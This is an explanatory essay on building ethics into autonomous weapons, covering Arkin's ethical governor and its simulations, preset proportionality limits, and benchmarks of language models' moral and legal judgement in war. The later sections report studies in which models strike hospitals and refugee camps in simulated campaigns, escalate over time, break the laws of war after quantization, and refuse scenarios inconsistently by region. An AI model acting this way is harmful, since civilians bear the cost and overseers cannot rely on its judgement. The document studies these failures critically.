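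Arkin's list of reasons why civilians die in war suggests another limit. It includes revenge and recklessness, which a robot would not feel, but also genocide, punishing a population and killing civilians to help the war effort. The people who give the orders often have these last three motives, and a robot without anger would carry out their orders unless its software stopped it.

### How the governor checks an attack

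Arkin's governor is named after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that moves and fires. When the control software generates a command to attack, the governor either allows or blocks it.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner state the requirement formally in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. The robot's response to a situation, ρ, must never belong to P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, the set of all unethical lethal responses. When the control software proposes a response in that set, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, or with an acceptable alternative. Working out which responses belong to the set is harder than stating the rule.

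The governor first turns sensor readings, intelligence and mission details into short statements that are either true or false, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near medical facility". One of the most important is "target discriminated", which means that the system has recognised the target with at least the level of certainty that people set before the mission. The governor posts these statements on a "blackboard", a shared store that its reasoning software can read, and recalculates them each time the control software proposes an attack.

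It then fetches its rules from two memories. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which stay the same across missions. The design requires "two-key" permission to change them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside the mission area, and others are obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. Each rule has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical formula for the machine. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, has the formula "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark".

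The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if the formula of any active prohibition is true. If it blocks the attack because a known enemy has surrendered or been wounded, it reclassifies him as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. If no prohibition applies, it checks the obligations and allows the attack only if at least one is true, so it also blocks lawful attacks that the mission does not require.

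An attack that passes both checks goes to the "collateral damage estimator", which looks for a proportionate way to carry it out:

1. It selects the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would do so, and discards any that would break a prohibition.
3. For the rest, it estimates deaths and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the lowest total.
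4. If even that total is too high for the importance of the target, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon.
5. If it runs out of weapons, it gives up.

When the governor blocks an attack at any of these stages, a component called the "lethality permitter" withholds the weapon. In the prototype, the robot then resumed its mission. The governor also reports which rule prevented the attack, so the planning software or a commander can try something else.

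### The convoy and the cemetery

Arkin's team tested the governor in 2009 in MissionLab, a program for simulating robots. The simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The team set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it recognised, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

In one scenario the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The team gave the weapons these made-up properties:

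| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

No prohibition initially rules out the attack, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The governor therefore checks the weapons, starting with the GBU-12, the most effective one.

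Some invented distances show how the search works. Suppose the hospital is 1,400 feet west of the convoy, the apartments are 1,400 feet north and the taxi is 800 feet south. A bomb that landed 1,000 feet west of the convoy would be 400 feet from the hospital and would damage it, so the governor discards that position. A bomb on the convoy would leave both buildings standing, but everyone in them would be within the 2,000-foot radius of harm to civilians. A bomb that landed 700 feet east and 700 feet south of the convoy would be about 990 feet from the vehicles, which is just close enough. It would be about 2,200 feet from both buildings, so their occupants would be safe, but about 700 feet from the taxi, whose occupants could die.

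The simulated governor produced a similar result. It found a position that spared the hospital and the apartments, and permitted the attack even though people in the taxi might be killed.

The governor could accept those deaths because it uses a table that rates the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The team rates the necessity of attacking targets like the convoy as a "relatively low" 2 in one place and as "moderate" in another. This inconsistency hardly matters in a simulation, but in a real attack the difference between 2 and 3 could decide whether the governor permitted a strike expected to kill several bystanders. A rating of 1 would have saved the people in the taxi. Someone also has to decide how many deaths count as "low" damage.

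Another weakness is that the search compares positions for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, so it never checks whether a Hellfire, with its 20-foot radius, would have harmed nobody. There is a military reason for this. If each missile had an independent 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, all four together would have only a 59 percent chance, compared with 90 percent for one bomb. But Arkin's team says the governor follows Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible and not merely to accept them as a side effect. The algorithm does not meet that requirement, because it never considers the safer weapon.

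The cemetery scenario is much simpler. Enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral inside a kill zone. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack without checking the obligations or searching for a weapon, however important the fighters are.

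This is the right result if the aim is to copy what the US military did, but the rule behind it is crude. The rule's wording forbids attacking cultural property, but its formula forbids attacking anything near cultural property. The rule also protects the graves rather than the mourners, so this prohibition would not have applied if the same people had held the funeral in an open field.

The team ran a series of scenarios and described these two in detail. They show that the program can apply its rules in the right order and find a less harmful place to drop a bomb, but not that it would kill fewer civilians than a human pilot, because the team invented the figures and supplied the facts. Above all, the design assumes that the robot can accurately recognise its targets. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that current technology can't do this in most situations, although they expect machines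 to overtake people eventually. If a camera mistook a wedding party for a group of soldiers, the governor could carry out every later step correctly and still approve the attack.

### Assigning responsibility and simulating guilt

Arkin's team built two further components, one for use before a mission and one for use after an attack goes wrong. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes the first, a "responsibility advisor". An operator logs in with her name, military ID number and the date of her last training, and chooses a mission that a commander has approved. The program shows her the obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and she must accept each before going on. It then shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

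The advisor also manages overrides. An operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, as with an emergency stop. If the governor has blocked the robot from firing, two people must authorise an override, and the operator must first tick off each rule that firing would break. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that any error is on the side of not firing.

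They offer the advisor as an answer to Sparrow, who thinks that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon does. The advisor does record who authorised what, but their only reported test was a feasibility experiment. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user to check whether the right warnings appeared. The experiment did not test whether the warnings change what real operators do. People routinely click through long agreements without reading them, and an officer in a hurry might do the same with the warnings.

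The other component, the "ethical adaptor", restricts a robot that has done more harm than it predicted. It uses a number that the team calls guilt, adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty, though Arkin and colleagues are clear that the robot feels nothing. The number rises when the robot finds that an attack has done more damage than it estimated, or when people criticise its conduct, and it never falls during a mission. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a set maximum, it loses all of them until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator overrides the lockout.

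In the team's example, a drone drops a bomb after predicting no civilian harm. Ground forces find that two civilians have died, and a nearby building is badly damaged. The adaptor gives each civilian death a weight of 1, and it adds 50 for exceeding the permitted casualties by one level and 25 for exceeding the permitted structural damage by one level. It multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

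0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum value is 100, but 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The drone goes on to its next target with Hellfires and kills more civilians than it had estimated, which raises the value to 100.

The team chose the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders, but the structure of the sum matters more than the values. Most of the 57.75 points come from the robot's misjudgment of the damage, and only 1.5 come from the two deaths. If the robot had correctly predicted the deaths, and the table had permitted them, its self-assessment would have added no points. The same attack would score 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. Most people would not think someone had a good conscience if that person felt less guilty about dead civilians whenever the mission mattered more. The adaptor still makes sense as a safety device, because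 a robot whose estimates have just proved wrong should not keep its largest bombs. But it works only if someone finds out what the attack did, which may require ground forces at the scene.

### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, which directly challenges this kind of design. Philosophical Disquisitions explains that they were dissatisfied with objections based on the shortcomings of present technology, since better technology might remove those shortcomings. If moral judgement cannot be codified, even perfect sensors will not enable a machine that follows a code to exercise it.

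If a weapon were banned from all attacks near cultural landmarks, it could not defend a town from enemy gunners firing from a cemetery. A programmer could add an exception for cemeteries that the enemy is using to fire from. But if the gunners stop firing and may start again, and a family arrives to bury someone, it is unclear whether the exception still applies. The programmer can add more conditions, but each one raises new questions about when it applies, and answering them takes the judgement that the rules were meant to replace.

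Arkin and colleagues reply that the governor does not have to contain all of morality. The laws of war and the rules of engagement state relatively clearly what they forbid and require, so fairly simple logic is enough, whereas a robot that cared for patients might need a richer kind. This is a good answer for a rule such as "do not bomb hospitals", but less good for the rule of proportionality, which depends on the word "excessive".

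Designers can also choose which mistakes to risk. A rule that forbids too much will sometimes stop a justified attack, and people may suffer as a result, as in the shelled town, but the weapon will not have killed the wrong person. So designers might be able to write rules that keep a weapon away from the hard cases, even if nobody can write down everything that matters morally.

The governor requires an obligation before it permits an attack, but an obligation can be as broad as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Within such an obligation, the governor permits anything that no prohibition rules out, including wrongs its programmers did not foresee. A more cautious design would permit attacks only in narrow circumstances that people had examined beforehand.

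### Restricting the place and the mission

Armed forces already do something like this. Computer scientists and philosophers who work on machine ethics call it "bounded morality", which means using a robot only where the moral questions are simple. Hellström gives the example of a robot built for taking a building and not for the full range of combat. His popular article *What is right and wrong for war robots?* (2012) applies the idea to the SGR-1 sentry gun, which guards a fenced border area that neither civilians nor soldiers may enter. The fence serves the same purpose as the Phalanx's kill box, and Arkin's governor also includes a rule against firing outside kill boxes. But a lost farmer who crossed the fence would still be a civilian, and a soldier who crossed with his hands up would still be surrendering. The fence makes such cases rarer but does not make the gun better at recognising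 them. Such cases are less likely in a missile's flight path, so a kill box is a better safeguard for the Phalanx than for the SGR-1.

For mobile robots, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon build the restrictions into the mission plan. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, represent a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area and then taking a sample. Each goal can end in success, in failure, or with the robot recognising that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The planner decides what happens in that last case. The robot might move to a different task, or have to consult a commander before using lethal force.

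The researchers then translate the chart into a formal language so a computer can check it before the mission starts. The check can establish that the vehicles can achieve their goals and that no route through the chart leads a vehicle to break a constraint. This is a stronger guarantee than Arkin's simulations could give, because it covers every route, not just the ones somebody thought to try. The researchers prefer this method to training a robot with numerical rewards, because the reward for completing the mission might outweigh the reward for behaving ethically.

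The guarantee holds only if the description of the robot is true. The formal language includes a property called "canIdentify", which states that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a given constraint. If the planner enters that a drone can identify hospitals, the proof assumes this is true without testing the camera. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the vehicle has this ability and that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. The logic had improved in the thirteen years since Arkin's prototype, but it still depended on the assumption that the robot could recognise what it needed to.

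### Proportionality and values set in advance

Proportionality is the hardest of the rules to program. Zając (2023) divides the judgement into three parts: an attacker estimates the harm to civilians, assesses the military advantage, and decides whether the harm is excessive compared with that advantage.

The first part suits a computer. Predicting whether a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a bridge will bring down nearby flats is a matter of physics, and military staffs already use software for it. Indirect harm, such as deaths after the blast knocks out a power station, is harder to predict, but Zając points out that power stations and hospitals rarely move, so a military can store their locations in the weapon's memory.

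Military advantage depends on plans that the weapon may have no information about. A single tank is usually worth little, but it is worth a great deal if it blocks the road that a general has chosen for a major offensive.

Deciding what is excessive is harder still, because civilian lives and military gains have no common unit. Zając describes an American captain in Afghanistan who was under fire, with two of his men wounded. After trying other ways to drive people out of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside, and killed them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that an army should trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. By that standard the strike was just about proportionate, assuming that the wounded men would otherwise have died. But Hurka does not think that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers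 must be wrong, since the comparison cannot be that exact. Zając adds that we would doubt the sanity of anyone who thought it acceptable to make seven families homeless to save a life but unacceptable to make eight homeless.

However, a program needs a cutoff somewhere, and Arkin's table has several. Zając objects that this only moves the vagueness, because people then have to argue about whether the expected harm is "low" or "medium" instead of whether it is "excessive". He concludes that no AI short of human-level intelligence and general understanding of the world could make the judgement itself.

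Zając does not think this rules out autonomous weapons. In his view, programmers and commanders make the decisions, not the weapons, so people only need to be able to make the judgement ahead of time. Often no judgement is needed, because civilians are seldom near warships or military aircraft, and some deserts and fortified zones have none. For an attack on a particular target, a commander can set the greatest acceptable harm beforehand, and the weapon can call off the strike if its estimate exceeds that limit. For conventional land battles, he proposes a "price tag", an acceptable level of civilian harm that people assign in advance to each type of military equipment.

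A preset limit on civilian deaths handles some surprises well. If a bus stops beside the target, the estimate of deaths goes up and the weapon holds fire. It may even apply the limit more reliably than a pilot, who might lower the estimate so that the strike can go ahead. Changes in the target's military value are a bigger problem. If the enemy abandons the tank, or the general calls off the offensive, destroying it may no longer justify any deaths, but the limit stays the same. Zając answers that a submarine crew out of radio contact may also act on outdated orders. That is true, but the crew might notice that the situation had changed, while the weapon would detect a change only if someone had programmed it to look for that particular one.

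Price tags would make this worse, because they apply to every tank of a type, wherever it is and whatever it is doing. They could also spread a bias in the original judgement to thousands of attacks, whereas a biased captain affects one attack at a time. Zając notes that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and to value their troops' lives above those of enemy civilians. However, lawyers can examine a written number before the fighting starts, which they cannot do with a captain's instinct. Preset values therefore seem acceptable for a brief attack on a known target, but much less so for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians for hours.

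### Competence, or judgement made in advance

A governed weapon arguably has a little moral competence. In the cemetery case, it holds its fire because the fighters are near protected property, which is at least close to the reason holding fire is right. If they moved to an empty part of the kill zone, it would attack. It assesses facts that the Phalanx does not, so it falls between operational and functional morality on Wallach and Allen's scale.

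But the governor is sensitive only to what people have listed. If someone switched off the rule about cultural property, it would let the drone bomb the funeral, because nothing else in the program would count the cemetery as a reason against it. The governor has a store of norms, the most basic of Malle and Scheutz's five elements, but it cannot learn new norms or detect when an old one does not fit. The name "artificial conscience" is misleading because a person with a conscience can object to the rules themselves, whereas the governor can only block actions that break them. The design could still improve the weapon's moral performance, which may be what matters most to a civilian in the kill zone.

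The governor also does not make the weapon less autonomous in the operational sense, because no person approves each attack. It uses decisions that people made earlier to limit what the weapon may do on its own. The drone in the simulation chose where to drop its bomb without human approval, but whoever filled in the table and rated the target had already judged, without knowing there would be a taxi, that the convoy was worth the lives of the people in it.

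## Moral judgement learned by language models

Arkin's governor protected the cemetery but not the mourners, because nobody had listed them. If someone described a plan to bomb a funeral to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the model would probably object wherever the funeral was held, even though nobody has given it a rule about funerals.

Language models learn moral judgement in two stages of training. In the first, "pretraining", developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Learning what people think about shooting prisoners helps the model continue a sentence such as "He threw down his rifle and raised his hands, so the patrol". But the internet also contains boasts about massacres, and a model that has only been pretrained may continue those just as fluently. In the second stage, developers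 show the model examples of good answers, then ask people to compare its answers and adjust it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Zhu and Lazar (2026) note in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that researchers had widely expected to need something else, such as a moral theory written in code. The two stages turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning.

Some developers also train their models on written principles. *Governing AI through character*, a study of what the AI company Anthropic has published about its model Claude, uses the term "moral compression" for turning people's many disagreements about right and wrong into a short principle, a trait or a score. Being "helpful" can conflict with being "harmless", and the company's choice of principles, labels and thresholds affects how the model resolves the conflict. Arkin's table similarly reduced the value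 of a target to a number from 1 to 5. Anyone can look up a row in that table, but training a language model adjusts billions of numbers at once, and no single one stands for hospitals or surrender, so people mostly learn what the model will do by testing it.

### Ability, permission and competence

Suppose an army headquarters installs a language model to answer officers' questions. A year later, the staff lets it draft attack plans for a colonel to approve. The year after that, it sends orders to drones by itself. The model has become far more autonomous, but its weights haven't changed, and it has learned nothing more about civilians.

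The army could also replace it with a model that reads maps better and plans faster, and go back to requiring the colonel's approval. The new model would be more capable and less autonomous. Its capability would not guarantee that it gives civilian lives their proper weight, since someone could train a very capable planner to ignore them.

Hellström's measure of autonomous power combines ability with permission, because a machine scores higher both for being able to do more and for doing it without help. That works well enough for a Phalanx, whose builders designed it for one job, but it hides an important difference between the two in a language model. Making a model more able takes months of training, during which developers can test it, while an officer can give it permission to act alone by changing a setting.

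### What a test of competence has to rule out

In February 2026, Nature published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper distinguishes moral competence from moral performance, which requires only that a model's outputs be morally appropriate, whatever produces them, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the two terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a particular occasion.

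Competence would be of practical value in a weapon because it would carry over to new situations. Good performance in a thousand tests is evidence about cases like the ones tested. Haas and colleagues think that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well in widespread use.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to such proof. One is the "facsimile problem", in which a model may be reproducing moral reasoning from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. That data probably includes the standard test questions and the experts' answers. They therefore want questions that no model has seen, designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear.

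Another obstacle, "moral multidimensionality", is that the right answer depends on many features of a case, while other features make no moral difference. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week is irrelevant. A good test would vary both kinds of feature to show which ones change the model's answer. Existing models can fail this sort of test badly. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

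The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral standards differ between cultures and fields, and a model's answers can reflect several incompatible points of view. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. The problem is somewhat smaller in war, because opposing armies are supposed to follow the same basic rules, though they may still disagree about what counts as "excessive".

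May does not believe current AI systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failing one test does not prove that a model lacks a capacity, since the format of the question may have caused the failure. It also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

### Dilemmas with the clutter left in

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They found that most of these papers checked whether models agreed with human judgements about carefully prepared cases. Whoever prepares a case removes nearly all the irrelevant detail, which is part of the work of moral judgement. A model working from a drone's camera footage would have to do that work itself.

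*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. The researchers gave six models twelve short dilemmas from published collections, such as one about a doctor with enough medicine for either a child or an elderly patient. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced them all. Each of the six tested had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else it would need to know. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each dilemma. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a machine.

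No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four did better at picking out the relevant features. The margins were modest. The researchers report their results as log-odds, and GPT-4o's lead of 0.33 on that task means that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one with a probability of

1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.33</sup>) ≈ 0.58

A second experiment used twelve new cases that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, to −0.35, which corresponds to winning about 41 percent of comparisons. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

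This result may show that clutter confuses language models, but the second set of cases was also new, so the models could no longer rely on having read them. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Professional philosophers also answered the second set and, surprisingly, the assessors did not rate them above lay people on any task. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or people recruited online reward a clear style as much as good moral judgement.

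Later models seem more consistent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 cases. The models listed the relevant features of each case, first in a plain version and then in one with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history added. Software scored how similar the two lists were in content, with 1 meaning identical. Lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61, while the two lists for the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The added material therefore changed how many features the models listed more than what those features were.

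That is encouraging, but the test was narrower than the 2025 study's. The software measured only whether a list stayed the same, so it would not detect a model that missed the child in the doorway both times. Kilov and colleagues also say that analysing cases in text does not establish moral competence in practice.

### Marking the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, marks answers by a more demanding method. For each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria (23,018 in all) and weighted each from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A second model then checked each answer against every criterion, adding points for positive criteria it met and subtracting points for negative ones. The main results cover the "thinking traces" of 14 models from 2025, which are the working that a model writes out before it answers.

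On average, the traces satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 percent of those about logically weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives slightly lower averages than its table.) Across models, the total score had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. The largest model in a family did not usually do best. This may be partly because smaller models tend to spell out more steps and so meet more criteria. When the researchers corrected for the length of the traces, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

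Zhu and Lazar think these results make the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written essays, and a sensible essay does not mention everything. So Zhu and Lazar gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the philosophers' task on a sample of 100 dilemmas. The models' lists covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of what the human lists contained, whereas their essays had scored around 70. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 percent of the human criteria broke *MOREBENCH*'s own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they had those criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

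Zhu and Lazar's complaint about the marking is fair. *MOREBENCH* contains some support for it, because experts who deliberately wrote high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas averaged only 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. But the reanalysis also has a weakness. Mistral 7B, a small and by now very old model, produced lists that covered 85.7 percent of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists did. A test that fails to rank Gemini above Mistral is probably measuring whether a model knows what sorts of thing can matter morally, and nearly all models know this. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent lists and still fail in a messier setting where it has to notice for itself what matters. They also accept that their results do not show whether a model judges for the right reasons.

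Weighing considerations requires more than listing them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to choose between three military targets of equal value. Attacking the first would force civilians to watch soldiers die, attacking the second would damage allied tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. If the model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third and the third worse than the first, it cannot be choosing the least wrong target, because by its own judgements there isn't one. It could still give a respectable justification for each choice.

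Wasson and colleagues looked for circular judgements, in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama, which of two everyday wrongs was worse. In 36 of 60 sets of questions, the model's more frequent choices fitted a single ranking, but only 8 sets passed when the model had to favour one option at least nine times in ten. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistency where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging all of a model's answers hid most of this inconsistency, so evaluations that report only averages may miss it. However, the order of options also affects people's judgements, and the models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that do reason.

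### Ninety simulated crises

These tests don't involve asking a model to attack anything, but Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in charge of simulated air campaigns. The companies that developed these models had contracts with the US Department of Defense. All three models are now old.

In each simulation, six imaginary countries faced a crisis over 14 turns, with the same model playing all six. On each turn a country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model.

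He counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each simulation. He also gave each of these targets a harm value, an estimate of civilian casualties based on three real attacks of the same kind. The value is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee camp and 221 for a residential area. The idea comes from a casualty threshold that US forces have used to decide who must approve a strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, some urban strikes reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense if they were expected to cause 35 civilian casualties.

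Suppose a model bombs three bridges, a railway station and a refugee camp. That makes four dual-use strikes and one civilian strike, with a mean harm value of

(5 + 5 + 5 + 30 + 86) / 5 = 26.2

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Mean harm value, turns 1–4 | Mean harm value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
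| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

Six countries each taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation. A program choosing at random would hit about 42 civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 avoided them most of the time. But the list gave these targets names such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so the models did not have to work out which targets were civilian. A coded rule like those in the ethical governor would have blocked every one of these strikes.

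The strikes also came in clusters, so the averages don't reflect a small, constant risk on every turn. Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90 amounts to 27 civilian strikes over 30 simulations, but all 27 happened in five simulations and the other 25 had none. LLaMA-3.1 averaged roughly five civilian strikes in each simulation that had any.

Across all three models, the mean harm value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and civilian strikes also became more frequent. The rising mean shows that the models moved on to more harmful kinds of target as the crisis went on, but it does not measure total harm. If the model in the example above bombed five more bridges, its mean would fall from 26.2 to 15.6, although the expected casualties would rise from 131 to 156.

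The reason for the escalation is harder to establish. The models may become less restrained over a long exchange, or they may be responding to a war that has actually worsened, since each country was reacting to five others with the same tendencies. Human players might escalate too, but Drinkall had none for comparison. He also acknowledges that the models may have been encouraged to strike because strikes made up half the actions on the list. His results are better evidence of differences between models than of how often any of them would bomb a hospital in a real war.

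### The law of war in 136 scenarios

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on situations closer to those a field commander faces. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and added legal difficulties such as human shields or a military target next to a protected building. Nine models had to recommend a course of action in tests run in January and February 2026.

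Two of the measures concern the law. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the model's plan respects, and the identification rate is the share that the model mentions. If a scenario involves four constraints, and the model's plan respects three but the model mentions only two, the compliance score is 75 percent and the identification rate is 50 percent. When a plan spares a school but the model doesn't mention that schools are protected, the model may have been following the law, or the quickest route may just have gone around the school.

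| Model | Scenarios refused | Identification rate | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
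| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop, and so plausibly on equipment in the field. They broke the law at 61 to 69 percent of opportunities, often by approving direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no sign in their output that these were protected. The best models made subtler mistakes, mainly about proportionality. Across all nine models, disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent.

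Compliance and identification rise together, and Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly break the law because they fail to notice that it applies. Consistent with this, they found that explicit reasoning, which five of the models can write out before they answer, was a highly effective safeguard against inadvertent violations.

Every model in the table complied more often than it mentioned the constraint. If both measures count the same constraints, at least a fifth of Qwen3.5-4B's lawful decisions respected a rule it never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, the minimum is under 2 percent. Mentioning a rule does not prove that the rule produced the decision, but a model that performed well without competence would be expected to comply at times without mentioning the rule.

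Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6, and complied less well with the law when it did answer. All three leading commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, even though the violence and the dilemmas there were just as serious and the region is irrelevant to the legal judgement.

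These scores probably overstate the leading models' performance somewhat, because two of the three language models that marked the answers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also took first and second place. The third marker, DeepSeek-V3.2, came fourth. Experts in military law wrote the checklists, which limits how far a marker could favour its own answers. Li and colleagues also discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but their more sensitive check needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which only the openly published models allow. They could not run it on the three highest-scoring models, so the facsimile problem is least settled for those.

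### Whether competence grows with ability

In *WARBENCH*, more capable models also seem to follow the law better. Li and colleagues scored each plan on tactics as well as law, and the nine models rank in almost the same order on both. *MOREBENCH*, however, found no relation between moral reasoning and general ability. This may be because it compared fairly capable models with one another. A relation that is obvious between a model small enough to run on a laptop and a large company's best model can disappear among models of similar ability.

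Of the several models tested in both Zhu and Lazar's study and *WARBENCH*, only Llama-3.2-3B is small. In Zhu and Lazar's study, it covered 81 percent of the considerations that philosophers had listed for moral dilemmas. In *WARBENCH*, it identified 25 percent of the legal constraints when planning military operations. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are almost equal, at 89 and 90 percent. The two tasks differ in many ways, and moral considerations are not the same as legal ones, so the small model's gap is only weak evidence. It suggests that even a very small model learns from its training text what kinds of thing matter, but that a more capable model is needed to identify them while doing another task.

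A model's legal compliance can fall much more than its tactical ability, however. To fit a model onto small hardware, engineers often store its numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. Li and colleagues reduced the three small models from 16 bits per number to 4. Qwen3.5-4B's tactical score fell by about a fifth, from 0.19 to 0.15, while its legal compliance fell by more than three fifths, from 38.5 to 14.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell to 7.5 percent. An army that checked only whether the compressed model could still plan would miss most of the damage. The models' moral performance fell sharply even though their permission to act had not changed.

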